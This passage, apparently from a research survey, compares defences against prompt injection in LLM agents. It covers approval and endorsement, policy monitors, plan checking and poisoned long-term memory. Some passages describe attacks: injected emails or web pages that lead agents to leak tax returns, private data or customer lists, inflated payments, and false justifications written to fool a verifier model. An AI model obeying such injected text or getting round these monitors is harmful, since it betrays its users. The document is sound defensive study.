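Some tests from 2026 use newer models but provide less evidence about the designs. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of injection attacks, included Claude Sonnet 4.6 in its tests of system-level defences but did not record how many tasks that model completed under them. Instead of CaMeL itself, it tested a "CaMeL-style" check that derives a policy from the user's request and applies it to shell commands, without CaMeL's interpreter or quarantined model. This check reduced utility less than Progent did but barely changed the attack success rate. *INFUSE* limits its conclusions to its own adaptations of Progent and CaMeL.

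Progent's results show how much such adaptations can affect utility. With attacks present, Progent reduced the completion rate by 15% to 20% of its undefended value in *AutoDojo*'s tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, depending on the attack. The reduction averaged 19% across Xu and colleagues' 15 models. In *INFUSE*, an adapted version reduced the rate by 64% to 75% on three of the four models with utility measurements. A result for one version of a defence on one benchmark may therefore be a poor guide to how another version performs elsewhere.

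### The comparisons side by side

The table below groups results by baseline, using AgentDojo runs without attacks. Scores are percentages of tasks completed, and differences are in percentage points. The FIDES results for GPT-4o and o1 come from Costa and colleagues and weight each suite equally. Those for GPT-5 come from Kolluri and colleagues and weight each task equally. Xu and colleagues tested the open-weight models, and Nikolaou and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5.

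| Baseline | Defence and model | Defended agent | Baseline agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended agent acts freely; defended agent gets no approvals | FIDES, GPT-4o | 50.0 | 84.3 | −34.3 |
| Undefended agent acts freely; defended agent gets no approvals | FIDES, o1 | 60.7 | 83.9 | −23.2 |
| Undefended agent acts freely; defended agent gets no approvals | FIDES, GPT-5 | 57.1 | 72.3 | −15.2 |
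| Undefended agent acts freely; defended agent gets no approvals | CaMeL, 15 open-weight models | 24.9 | 59.4 | −34.5 |
| Undefended agent acts freely; defended agent gets no approvals | CapLite, 15 open-weight models | 28.1 | 59.4 | −31.3 |
| Undefended agent needs approval for every consequential action; neither agent gets any | FIDES, GPT-5 | 57.1 | 35.1 | +22.0 |
| Basic planner under the same policies; neither agent gets approvals | FIDES, GPT-4o | 50.0 | 41.9 | +8.1 |
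| Basic planner under the same policies; neither agent gets approvals | FIDES, o1 | 60.7 | 44.4 | +16.3 |
| Basic planner under the same policies; neither agent gets approvals | FIDES, GPT-5 | 57.1 | 43.4 | +13.7 |
| Undefended agent; policies off for both | FIDES, GPT-4o | 60.6 | 84.3 | −23.7 |
| Undefended agent; policies off for both | FIDES, o1 | 77.6 | 83.9 | −6.3 |
| Undefended agent; unlimited approvals for both | FIDES, GPT-5 | 78.9 | 72.3 | +6.6 |
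| No undefended agent tested | CaMeL, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.5 | None | Unknown |

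## Human approval as part of the cost

When a policy blocks a call that the user wanted, the agent can ask the user either to approve the call or to endorse the untrusted data behind it as trustworthy. The choice affects how often the agent interrupts the user and how much harm a wrong answer from the user can do.

### Approving a call and endorsing data

An approval covers one tool call. Suppose the planner has read a stranger's email, which taints its context, and then requests a payment. The monitor holds the payment until the user answers. If the user approves, the agent pays, but its context stays tainted, so the next consequential action needs another approval.

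In an endorsement, the agent asks the user to certify that the data in a variable is safe before the planner opens it. If the user agrees, the system relabels the data as trusted, and the planner can read it without tainting its context. The agent can take later consequential actions without asking the user again.

Kolluri and colleagues illustrate the difference with a harmless email that is labeled untrusted and contains a ten-item to-do list. Each item requires a consequential action. The user can either endorse the email once, or let the planner read it unendorsed and then approve each of the ten calls.

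Suppose an attacker adds an eleventh item telling the agent to email the user's tax return to a stranger. A user who approves each call sees a request that names the tax return and the stranger's address, and can refuse it while accepting the other ten. If they approve it by mistake, the stranger gets the tax return, but any further injected action needs another approval. A user who endorses the email sees the list only once, before the agent has proposed anything. If they overlook the extra item, the agent sends the tax return and carries out any other consequential action the attacker put in the email, all without asking.

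Mistakenly endorsing an email that contains an injection can also expose secrets, because an agent with a trusted context is allowed to send confidential data to someone who is not a permitted reader. The error can outlast the task. If the agent copies text from the endorsed email into a file, that text keeps its trusted label when the agent opens the file later.

Endorsing a text can also be the harder judgement, because the user has to decide whether it could mislead a model, perhaps through invisible characters, without knowing which calls will follow.

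Prudentia, the agent that Kolluri and colleagues built on FIDES, can ask the user either question. It has no equivalent of endorsement for confidentiality, so the user cannot declare a secret document free to share. Kolluri and colleagues argue that releasing private information depends too much on the situation for blanket approval, so the user must approve each call that would send it.

### How Prudentia plans

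Prudentia leaves FIDES's enforcement code unchanged and gives the planner more information. Its tool descriptions state which tools are consequential, which send data out and which the agent may always use. The planner also tracks whether its context is still trusted.

Before it opens a variable, the planner has to call a planning tool. It writes down why it needs the contents, why the quarantined model cannot do the job, and which consequential calls it expects to make afterwards. Its instructions then give a simple rule:

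```
If it expects more than one consequential call:
    ask the user to endorse the variable, then open it

If it expects one such call or none:
    open the variable without endorsement
    (the user approves the call if the planner makes it)
```

When the planner opens a variable without endorsement, Prudentia reveals all the others too, because the context is already tainted and hiding them no longer helps. Prudentia therefore instructs the planner to make whatever consequential calls it can before opening a variable this way.

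In one test run, the user asked for a summary of the day's appointments and a password-reset link from a recent email. The planner classified both requests as needing no consequential action, so it opened the appointment descriptions without seeking the user's endorsement. When the quarantined model failed to extract the link, the planner opened the email without endorsement too. The agent finished without asking the user anything, whereas always seeking endorsement would have interrupted them for no benefit.

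If the planner predicts one consequential call but makes five, the user has to answer five approval requests. The planner cannot skip these requests, because FIDES's code determines which calls need approval.

### Results on AgentDojo

Kolluri and colleagues compared Prudentia with FIDES and two simpler agents. Basic is undefended and asks for approval before every consequential action. Basic-IFC is the basic planner with labels. The table shows their results with o3-mini, without attacks. Prudentia's approval load includes endorsements.

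| Agent | Tasks completed without approvals (TCR@0) | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Approval load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 24.3% | 62.5% | 48.2 |
| Basic-IFC | 35.5% | 62.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 64.3% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | 69.8% | 16.4 |

Without approvals, Prudentia completed 9 percentage points more tasks than FIDES and almost 35 more than Basic. The gap between Basic-IFC and Basic was 9.7 points with o4-mini and 11.2 with o3-mini. The gap between FIDES and Basic-IFC was 10.7 points with o4-mini and 14.6 with o3-mini. The paper's text mentions the o4-mini gaps without naming the model.

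Prudentia's advantage over FIDES depends heavily on the model:

| Model | TCR@0, FIDES | TCR@0, Prudentia | Unlimited approvals, FIDES | Unlimited approvals, Prudentia | Load, FIDES | Load, Prudentia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.3% | 42.5% | 56.3% | 61.4% | 7.8 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini | 50.1% | 59.1% | 64.3% | 69.8% | 18.8 | 16.4 |
| o4-mini | 53.2% | 59.4% | 75.7% | 73.2% | 36.8 | 19.2 |
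| GPT-5 | 57.1% | 72.7% | 78.9% | 80.0% | 41.3 | 7.3 |

With GPT-5, Prudentia averaged about one question to a human for every eleven tasks completed, while FIDES averaged about one for every two. Only about seven of the tasks Prudentia completed needed any human help, with roughly one question each.

With o4-mini, Prudentia halved the approval load but completed 2.5 points fewer tasks than FIDES when approvals were unlimited. That difference is smaller than the standard deviation between Prudentia's runs, which was 5.2 points. Prudentia completed slightly more tasks when the user would answer at most one question per task (70.3% against 68.5%), and FIDES completed slightly more when the limit was three (73.6% against 72.4%).

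GPT-4o, the only model in the table without built-in reasoning, did worse with Prudentia than with FIDES on two of the three measures. It completed fewer tasks without help and needed three times as many approvals. Kolluri and colleagues say that reasoning models cope better with the added complexity.

On data-independent tasks, Prudentia's completion rate without approvals was up to 25% higher than FIDES's, which the Prudentia paper attributes to opening fewer variables unnecessarily. On data-dependent tasks, its approval load was up to 2.5 times lower, which the paper attributes to the choice between endorsement and approval. These explanations are plausible, but comparing results by task type cannot separate the effect of endorsement from that of the longer instructions and the planning tool.

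The extra planning also costs money. With GPT-4o, a task cost between 3.9 and 6.3 cents under Prudentia, depending on the suite, about 1.9 to 2.5 times as much as under FIDES. Kolluri and colleagues did not try to reduce this cost, but they suggest training the model on Prudentia's instructions so that the agent does not have to send them in full each time.

### WASP

Kolluri and colleagues also tested Prudentia on WASP, a 2025 benchmark of injection attacks on agents that use a web browser. The agent visits copies of Reddit and GitLab, a site where programmers share code, and either posts a comment or upvotes a post. Attackers have hidden instructions in forum posts and bug reports. The benchmark combines the two user tasks with 21 attack goals and two ways of delivering each attack, for a total of 84 tests.

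The agent reads each page as a structured list of its elements. Prudentia stores anything written by a site's users in variables. It treats the rest of the page, such as buttons and text boxes, as trusted and shows it to the planner. Clicking, typing and opening an address all require a trusted context. The table gives the range across GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini and o4-mini.

| Measure | GitLab, Basic | GitLab, Prudentia | Reddit, Basic | Reddit, Prudentia |
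|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 14.6–29.2% | 0% | 36.1–61.1% | 0% |
| Approvals per task | 2.9–3.7 | 0 | 1.0–1.7 | 0 |
| Tasks completed | 62.5–72.9% | 72.9–85.4% | 25.0–47.2% | 50.0–63.9% |

Prudentia stopped every attack without asking the user anything. It also completed more tasks than Basic in seven of the eight combinations of model and site, and the same number in the eighth. Prudentia's planner never received the injected text, which often diverted Basic from its task.

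However, both user tasks are data-independent. An agent can find the upvote button without reading the post above it, so it never has to open a variable and needs neither endorsement nor approval. Kolluri and colleagues report that FIDES achieves similar results on WASP. The benchmark therefore shows that hiding user-written text works well for simple browser tasks, but it provides no evidence about Prudentia's choice between the two questions. A request to fix the problem described in a bug report would be a harder test.

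### Approving a tool and approving an exact call

Approvals also differ in how much they permit. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* compares two versions of an agent that answers Alice's email. In each round, the agent reads an email, Alice approves a reply, and the agent sends it. The agent's memory also holds private data that the plan never sends.

In the first version, Tool Approval, Alice's approval permits the next use of the sending tool, whatever the message contains. An attacker's email tells the model to send the private data, and the model does so just after Alice has approved her reply. Because she has approved one message, the monitor lets the injected one through. This uses up the approval, so the monitor then blocks Alice's own reply.

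In Call Approval, Alice's answer permits only a call with the exact arguments she saw. The monitor blocks the injected message unless it is identical to her reply, and then the attacker receives text she had already agreed to send. Dongol proves that this version is relatively secure, meaning that an injection does not let the attacker tell apart any secrets that the agent would keep hidden without it. The proof covers every injection that tries to send a message, provided that the model eventually stops obeying injections and the attacker sees only the content and order of messages.

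An attacker who can time the messages can also learn whether the private data equals Alice's reply. If it does, the injected call succeeds and the message goes out one step early; otherwise, the monitor blocks the injected call and the message goes out at the planned step. This leaks far less than Tool Approval does, and Dongol recommends approving exact calls rather than tools.

Coding agents often let users grant broader permission than either version does. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, GitHub's Copilot CLI and OpenAI's Codex let users approve an action once or grant wider permission for a session or longer. Session-wide permission for a tool has the same weakness as Tool Approval and is not limited to one call.

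Users may not know what they are approving even when they see the exact command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of agents' access to users' files, gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs a script that can contain any code. Similarly, if Prudentia prompted a user to approve an email to `$VAR1`, the user could judge the request only if the screen showed the address stored in the variable.

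### Confirmation fatigue

Kolluri and colleagues' tests involved no real users. On AgentDojo, they assumed that a user would always answer correctly and so would stop any consequential call that came from an injection, which makes approval look like a perfect defence. On WASP, they counted an attack on Basic as successful whenever it diverted the agent, so the results give approval no credit for calls that an attentive user might have refused.

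Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how attentive users are to permission requests. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with its coding agent in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

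If users caught injected calls at the same overall rate, about six in seven would get through. Real users might catch more, because the testers were not working on their own projects and a bad command threatened nothing they cared about. They might also catch fewer, because a payment to a plausible account number may be harder to recognise as an attack than a clearly dangerous command. Each tester saw only one such command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. Anthropic published the study to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check, so it had an interest in the result.

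*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) asked 16 participants about their habits before a study of permission requests. Only three said they read the requests carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" simply to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 problem reports and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without review, and in 31 the request did not give the user enough information to judge. Some reports involved both.

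Anthropic also says that users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests. These users may not be careless, since most of the commands are probably safe. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits, which suggests that they look more closely at a plan than at a single command. But they may reject a plan because they dislike the approach, not because they noticed a danger.

How a request is presented may explain part of this difference. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval methods, notes that plans and previews of file changes give users the most information. Most approval requests in products show only a raw command on a single line. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that an agent that labels its data could show users where the data came from and whether it is trusted, since an attacker cannot alter the labels. They leave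 the design of the approval screen to future work and warn that attackers may try to manipulate anything else it displays.

Fatigue is another reason to reduce the number of requests. If users become less careful with each one, they should pay more attention to each of Prudentia's 7 requests over AgentDojo's 97 tasks than to each of Basic's 52. But when one of those 7 requests is an endorsement, a careless answer can permit many actions. Anthropic's experiment tested single commands, so it does not show whether people would notice an injected item in a document they were asked to endorse.

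Fatigue also affects how to interpret the completion rates. With GPT-5, Prudentia completed 72.7% of tasks without approvals, and code checked every consequential action in those runs. The further 7 percentage points depended on a person's answers, so protection against injection in those tasks depends on the user's attention.

Anthropic's auto mode replaces manual approval with a model that checks the agent's actions. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the same experiment. In a separate test of 72 injection scenarios, no attack succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. However, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so the test is weak evidence of what it adds. Like other model-based checks, auto mode is a probabilistic defence, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live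 systems themselves.

Approvals also catch mistakes unrelated to attacks, so Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that information-flow control can replace them only for security. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a check tuned mainly for such mistakes, including actions that go beyond what the user authorised. The check missed 17% of 52 real examples of this overstepping. Anthropic calls it an improvement for users who had switched approvals off, but arguably a step back for those who had carefully reviewed every action.

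## Writing policies and changing plans

A runtime monitor enforces whatever policy it is given, so an attack that a loose policy allows gets through every time. An overly strict policy blocks work the user wanted, or adds another approval request to the many that users already skim.

*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same rule can be both too strict and too loose. Its example is CaMeL's policy for AgentDojo's `send_money` tool, which roughly requires that the recipient come from the user and be allowed to see the call's other arguments. This blocks payment of a genuine bill that arrived by email, just as a similar policy blocked the message to Bob's real address. But if a user asks the agent to pay Joe back for flowers he bought at a particular shop, and the agent looks up the price online, an attacker with text on a web page can inflate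 the amount. The policy allows the payment because it doesn't check where the amount came from.

Requiring the amount to come from a trusted source as well would stop the inflated payment, but it would also stop the agent from paying Joe the right price, which comes from the same web page. The right rule depends on the user's request, which a developer doesn't know when writing one rule per tool.

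### Who writes the rules

Policy authors depend on the developers who define a tool's arguments, because a policy can check only what those arguments expose. An email tool with a separate recipient field is easy to restrict, but if a command-line tool accepts a single string, the policy author has to match patterns in text.

The tool's developer may also have to specify how far its results can be trusted. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) proposes PFI, a defence in which developers can mark tool results as trusted, untrusted or transparent. Transparent results take the trust level of the tool's input. PFI treats unmarked results as untrusted, which is safe but produces frequent alerts. Users can respond to an alert by trusting the source once, always or never. PFI applies "always" and "never" to later data from that source, so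 users who choose either are writing policy, probably while busy with another task.

Organisations have their own rules, such as a ban on sending customer records outside the company. Progent, a system from Shi, He and colleagues (2025), lets an organisation, a developer and a user each write a fixed policy, and ranks the policies by priority. A lower-ranked policy can restrict the agent further but cannot allow a call that a higher-ranked one forbids.

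### Progent and policies written by a model

No one can write a policy by hand for every possible request, so Progent has a language model write one for each task. Code then checks every tool call against the policy. Rules that forbid a call override rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that no rule covers.

In Shi and colleagues' main example, a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The model first writes a policy that allows only a search for that email. The email turns out to ask for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account. After the agent has looked up the account name, the policy is:

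```
allow search_emails    when sender = "alice@gmail.com"
                       and subject = "TODOs for the week"
allow get_slack_info
allow read_emails      when recent = 20
allow send_slack_msg   when to = "alice"
```

One of the recent emails contains an injection telling the agent to forward the inbox to an attacker. The policy has no rule for sending email, so Progent blocks the call and returns an error. The agent then posts the summary.

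The model had to read Alice's email to extend the policy, so an attacker's email could influence the policy too. Progent limits this with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. The solver looks for any tool call that the new policy would allow and the old one would not:

```
Allowed(P) = the set of tool calls that policy P allows

Narrowing:  Allowed(new) ⊆ Allowed(old)   applied automatically
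Expansion:  any other change              needs approval
```

An update that limits Slack messages to `alice` narrows the agent's permissions, while one that adds permission to send email expands them, even if it also removes ten other permissions. The agent's permissions can therefore grow only with approval, a property that Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement. As a second precaution, the model decides whether an update might be needed before it sees the tool's result.

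The solver compares two policies but cannot check whether either one suits the task. If the model's first policy allows payments to anyone, a later update can keep that permission without approval. A malicious update that narrows the policy also passes. For example, before the agent knows the user's Slack name, the policy allows messages to any account, so an injection could get the model to restrict messages to the attacker's account. This gives the attacker no new permission, but it blocks the message the user wanted.

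With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, with little change in utility. On ASB, another benchmark of attacks on agents, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these tests, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every policy expansion to represent a careless user. The solver's verdicts therefore had no effect on the results, so the low rates measure how well GPT-4o wrote policies and don't isolate the benefit of monotonic confinement.

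With the initial policy and no updates, 2.5% of attacks succeeded. Denying every expansion of the policy was the most secure automatic setting. Human review of the initial policy and each expansion brought the rate to zero, but this assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness who would never allow payments to an unrestricted recipient. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so a real user would have had few expansions to review.

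*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises both handwritten and model-updated policies in Progent. The guarantee depends on the rules being correct and complete, and people make mistakes when they write them by hand. Letting a model update the rules adds vulnerabilities, because the safety of the update then depends on prompt engineering. Xiang and colleagues also object that Progent feeds unrestricted tool results to the model that changes the policy. Their criticism predates the solver check, which addresses it when someone reviews and rejects a proposed expansion of the policy. The objection still applies when expansions are approved automatically, and neither version of Progent verifies the initial policy.

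The evidence slightly favours having policies written by people who know the tools well. Most of the attacks that succeeded on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of the tools the task needed. Hand-written rules reduced the attack success rate to zero, but the people who wrote them knew which tools to trust. Shi and colleagues doubt that someone without that knowledge could tell the attackers' tools from the ones the task needed.

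The quality of a model-written policy also depends on the model. Progent cut successful attacks by about 97% in its developers' AgentDojo tests, but by only 71% in Xu and colleagues' tests, where the models, mostly small and open-weight, wrote their own policies. CapLite avoids this dependence on the model.

### CaMeLoT: checking a plan before it runs

Progent and CaMeL both check one tool call at a time. Some rules, such as "get approval before disconnecting a computer" or "close every ticket you open", apply to a sequence of calls. CaMeLoT (Nikolaou et al., September 2026) extends CaMeL with such rules and checks them before the agent calls any tool.

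CaMeLoT takes the complete program that CaMeL's planner has already written and converts it into a finite-state machine, a diagram of every step the program could take and every route between steps. It marks each step with the tool called and whether the arguments come from untrusted data. A model checker, a program that searches all the routes, then tests the diagram against rules written in temporal logic, a notation for statements about order and time.

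One of the rules is for an agent that handles security alerts. If the agent opens an incident ticket, it must later resolve the incident or escalate it to the response team:

```
AG( call_create_incident_ticket →
    AF( call_resolve_incident ∨ call_escalate_to_ir_team ) )
```

`AG` means "at every step on every route", and `AF` means "eventually, on every route". The following plan, shortened here, breaks the rule. It is the safe plan from the tests without its last call, `resolve_incident`:

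```
alert = get_last_alert(severity="HIGH")
scan_attachments(alert=alert)
host = confirm_host(hostname="workstation-17")
ticket = create_incident_ticket(title="High-severity alert")
request_ir_approval(incident=ticket)
isolate_host(hostname=host)
```

CaMeL doesn't block this plan, because each call in it is acceptable by itself and the fault is a call that never happens. The model checker finds a route that ends with the ticket still open and returns it as a counterexample. CaMeLoT then describes the route to the planner in plain language and prompts it for a corrected plan, repeating the check until a plan passes or it reaches the repair limit.

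Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven such rules and an unsafe plan for each. CaMeLoT caught all seven plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL that tracked only untrusted data caught one. The researchers chose rules that CaMeL cannot express, so the result shows that CaMeLoT works as designed but doesn't measure its advantage on typical work. In another test, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote four bad plans in response to requests such as "skip approval because time is short". CaMeLoT caught all four, and CaMeL caught none.

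CaMeLoT could reproduce 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies in full. Others depend on facts that exist only during a run, such as who can read a file at that moment, so CaMeL still has to check them. On AgentDojo's 97 tasks, without attacks and with repair of policy violations switched off, the two systems compared as follows:

| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Both allowed the plan, and it did what the user asked | 42 |
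| Both allowed the plan, but it did not do what the user asked | 22 |
| Both blocked the plan | 17 |
| Only CaMeLoT passed the plan | 9 |
| Only CaMeL passed the plan | 7 |

CaMeLoT is meant to run in front of CaMeL, so a plan has to pass both. On these figures, the combination would complete 42 tasks, compared with 49 for CaMeL alone, unless repair recovered some of the other seven. Six of the seven were in Workspace, where trust often depends on facts such as who wrote a calendar entry. CaMeLoT treats data as untrusted when it cannot establish such facts in advance, which probably explains most of these refusals. It also ignores the conditions on branches and loops, so it can reject a plan because of a route the program would never take.

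CaMeLoT can also use a model to turn the user's request into rules. The model fills in fixed templates such as "A must happen before B", and code rejects unknown tool names and translates the completed templates into temporal logic. When four models wrote the formulas directly, the weakest produced a fully valid set for 12 of the 97 tasks and the best for 96. With the templates, every formula was valid.

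The fixed forms guarantee that the checker can read the rule, but not that the rule expresses what the user meant. The model identified exactly the actions a task required in 85 of 97 cases, or 88 with credit for actions that the request made conditional.

### Plans and policies that change during a task

Checking a plan in advance helps only if the plan still works once the agent has read the data. Xiang and colleagues argue that a general-purpose agent often has to revise both its plan and its policy as it works, and they take three positions on how it should do so.

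Their first position is that replanning and policy updates are necessary. They describe an agent that has to fetch last week's sales from a billing service but finds that the service has retired the address in the agent's plan. The agent would have to consult the new documentation, change the plan and get permission to use the new address. An agent investigating a crash may also discover that the evidence is in a log file nobody mentioned. A policy written at the start could not have allowed access to that file without also allowing access to many others.

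This position requires a channel from the quarantined model back to the planner, which the dual LLM pattern forbids. Xiang and colleagues accept that attackers can exploit this channel and consider protecting it the central research problem.

Second, they argue that some security decisions need a language model or another learned model. Code can forbid writing outside a folder, but it cannot easily determine whether a new web address serves the user's purpose. The system should use a model for such decisions, but tightly limit its input and what it may decide. For example, the model could receive a structured record of the task and one proposed change, but not the web page that prompted the change.

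In one proposal, the agent lists the instructions it plans to follow, and code traces each to its source by matching the text. The system can then block instructions from untrusted sources or ask the user about them. In another proposal, a model writes a small program to check a tool's result. If the user wants a company's fourth-quarter revenue, the program accepts only a number from the correct cell of the results table and ignores the rest of the page.

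Both proposals limit the attacker's options but don't eliminate them. The record of a proposed change may contain a web address the attacker chose, and an attacker who controls the whole page can put a false number in the correct cell. Xiang and colleagues concede that using a model rules out a complete formal guarantee. They aim to make simple attacks fail and sophisticated ones difficult. Their paper sets out a research direction and does not test these designs.

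The third position concerns ambiguity that even a perfect model could not resolve. For example, only the user knows which emails count as "urgent", and a developer who asks an agent to reproduce a reported bug may or may not want it to run the download command in the report. Xiang and colleagues want agents to ask the user about such cases, preferably at the start of a task, and to learn the user's preferences so they ask less often.

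### Where judgement re-enters in PFI, DRIFT and PlanGuard

PFI, DRIFT and PlanGuard all begin with a planner that has read only trusted text. They differ in what untrusted text can influence after that, and in who or what decides whether to allow that influence.

| Defence | What untrusted text can influence | Who or what judges it |
|---|---|---|
| PFI | Values the planner passes on unread; the plan itself, if the user agrees | The user, after code raises an alert |
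| DRIFT | Changes to the planned sequence of calls | One model judges the changes; another removes suspicious instructions |
| PlanGuard | Arguments of the tools in the reference set | A model, when the arguments differ from the expected ones |

Of the three, PFI is the closest to FIDES, but it uses an untrusted agent where FIDES uses a quarantined model. Code alerts the user whenever untrusted data would enter a privileged call or the final answer. If the planner needs to follow instructions in the data, such as those in a software installation guide, it has to request them explicitly, and the user has to confirm that they are trustworthy. This confirmation is the same kind of decision as an endorsement in Prudentia, and a mistake has the same consequences.

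The untrusted agent has no tools by default, but a developer can give it some that seem harmless, such as web search. If the agent also reads private emails, an injection in one email could make it put the contents of another into a search query.

On AgentDojo, PFI scored 56% on a combined measure of utility and security, compared with 28% for an ordinary agent, and Kim and colleagues report that no attacks succeeded. Xiang and colleagues point out that the planner can have trouble acting on results it cannot read, and that some tasks need the information hidden from it.

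*DRIFT* (2025) relies more on models. When the agent departs from its planned sequence of calls, a model called the Dynamic Validator accepts or rejects the change. Another component, the Injection Isolator, removes from the agent's memory instructions that conflict with the user's request, so they cannot affect later steps.

This lets the agent adapt without interrupting the user, but the check on plan changes is probabilistic. The isolator has to read the attacker's text to find the instructions in it. Removing those instructions protects the validator to some extent, but Xiang and colleagues think an adaptive attacker might still steer the agent's actions and mislead the validator. Shi and colleagues add that DRIFT has no equivalent of Progent's solver to show when an update grants new permissions.

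### How secure is PlanGuard's isolated planner?

*PlanGuard* makes the strongest claim of the three, that isolating the planner ensures the "absolute security" of the defence's foundation. This is right in the narrow sense that the text of an email cannot change the reference set of expected calls, because the planner never sees that text. But the paper goes further and concludes that the agent's actions cannot deviate from what the user intended.

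Its own example contradicts that. If the user asks the agent to "Pay the bill in the email", the planner can predict a payment but not the account or the amount. Suppose an attacker has altered the bill. The defence would proceed as follows:

1. The planner adds a payment to the reference set without knowing the correct arguments.
2. The agent reads the bill and requests a payment to the attacker's account.
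3. Code finds the payment tool in the set but no matching arguments, so it suspends the call.
4. A model called the Intent Verifier decides whether the payment fits the user's request.

The verifier has no trusted account number to compare with the attacker's. *PlanGuard* acknowledges this limitation and proposes addressing it by extracting the values with fixed rules. That would make the extraction more predictable, but a rule that copies the account number from an altered bill would still copy the attacker's number.

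The verifier may also be open to injection. The paper argues that an attacker would struggle to fit a malicious prompt into an argument such as a date or an amount, because the tool would reject the format. But the verifier also receives the agent's reasoning for the call. The agent writes this after reading the attacker's text, and no format restricts it, so an injection could make the agent write a persuasive false justification. The paper does not consider this attack.

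The reported experiments do not test either weakness. On the InjecAgent benchmark, *PlanGuard* reduced the attack success rate from 72.8% to zero, even though the agent's prompt told it to obey any command in a tool's result. The first stage alone also reached zero. The benchmark's attacks mostly try to make the agent call a tool unrelated to the request, and the first stage blocks those calls by tool name. A fair test of the second stage would use attacks that keep the right tool but change its arguments. Xiang and colleagues identify the lack of such attacks as a general gap in benchmarks, and give the example of changing a $100 transfer to $1,000.

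### Use in products

Microsoft's release of FIDES in Agent Framework is the clearest documented case of adoption. But Agent Framework is a toolkit, so the release does not establish that any particular assistant runs with FIDES enabled.

A sponsored article that SC Media published in August 2026 claims that no mainstream agent program has adopted CaMeL or the dual LLM pattern. It names Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot Agent and Gemini CLI, and adds that no version of CaMeL is ready for production use. The author works at the security company Sophos and isn't a developer of any of these products. For Claude Code, the claim is consistent with Anthropic's account of auto mode, in which a model reviews the agent's actions. That account doesn't cover the other four, so the article is the only source for the wider claim.

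Simpler controls outside the model are more common. According to SC Media, most agent programs offer some form of sandbox, though it is often off by default. Claude Code's sandbox uses the operating system to restrict access to files and the network. This limits the damage a hijacked agent can do, but an agent that legitimately holds a secret and can reach the internet can still leak it.

Amazon may be moving towards explicit policies. Nikolaou and colleagues report that it has added support for temporal rules through a project called Dogwood, but they find it unclear how Amazon's agent guardrails use these rules. *Agent Policy Engine Design*, a blog post by an outside developer, describes a policy check between agents and their tools in Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore service. Neither source describes separating planning from reading untrusted data.

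Developers can add some of these defences to existing products themselves. Shi and colleagues connected Progent to two popular toolkits, LangChain and OpenAI's Agents SDK, and to OpenHands, a coding agent. The attack success rate fell to around 1% in each. They left OpenHands' code unchanged and routed its traffic through a separate program that applies the policy. That program receives only calls to external tools, so it can't check calls to tools built into the agent.

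## Long-lived agents and groups of agents

Most of the guarantees described so far cover one request handled by one agent. But many agents keep notes between requests or pass work to other agents, and either practice can make untrusted text look like the user's own words.

Suppose Maya asks her scheduling agent to find out when her colleague Ben is free and remember the answer. Her agent asks Ben's agent, which reads Ben's calendar. The calendar contains an invitation from an outsider with a hidden instruction to email the week's calendar to an outside address, and Ben's agent copies that instruction into its answer. A week later, Maya asks her agent to book the meeting at the time Ben gave.

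The injection can reach a planner in two new ways. Maya's agent may recall the answer as one of its own notes, or paste it into a message to Ben's agent, which then treats it as a request.

### How a saved note loses its origin

After a session, many agents use a model to condense the conversation into short notes, then add the relevant notes to the model's input in later sessions. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a note can keep an attacker's instruction while losing its suspicious wording and the record of its source.

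Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, gives the example of a web page containing an instruction to send the customer list to a certain address whenever backups come up. The agent saves the instruction as a note in its own words. Weeks later the user asks about backups, and the agent recalls the note and sends the list.

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured how often such attacks work. They arranged AgentDojo tasks into sequences of sessions and put one injection into one tool result. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the agent carried out the attacker's goal in at least one later session in 15–46% of sequences, depending on which of five memory systems it used. Tuning the injection to each memory system raised the range to 30–71%. In a test that was harder for the attacker, with about 50 harmless conversations already in memory and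 tasks from all four suites mixed together, the range was 0–45%. These agents had no defence of the kind described here.

Louck argues that CaMeL and FIDES would not help, because they protect a single session and assume that memory is clean. In his tests, a stand-in for such systems let through as many attacks as having no defence, because it was designed to trust whatever is in memory. FIDES itself labels the data that a tool writes, so a note saved through a correctly labelled memory tool would stay untrusted. This protection fails if the memory system works outside FIDES's control or rewrites notes without keeping their labels.

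### What SPA stores

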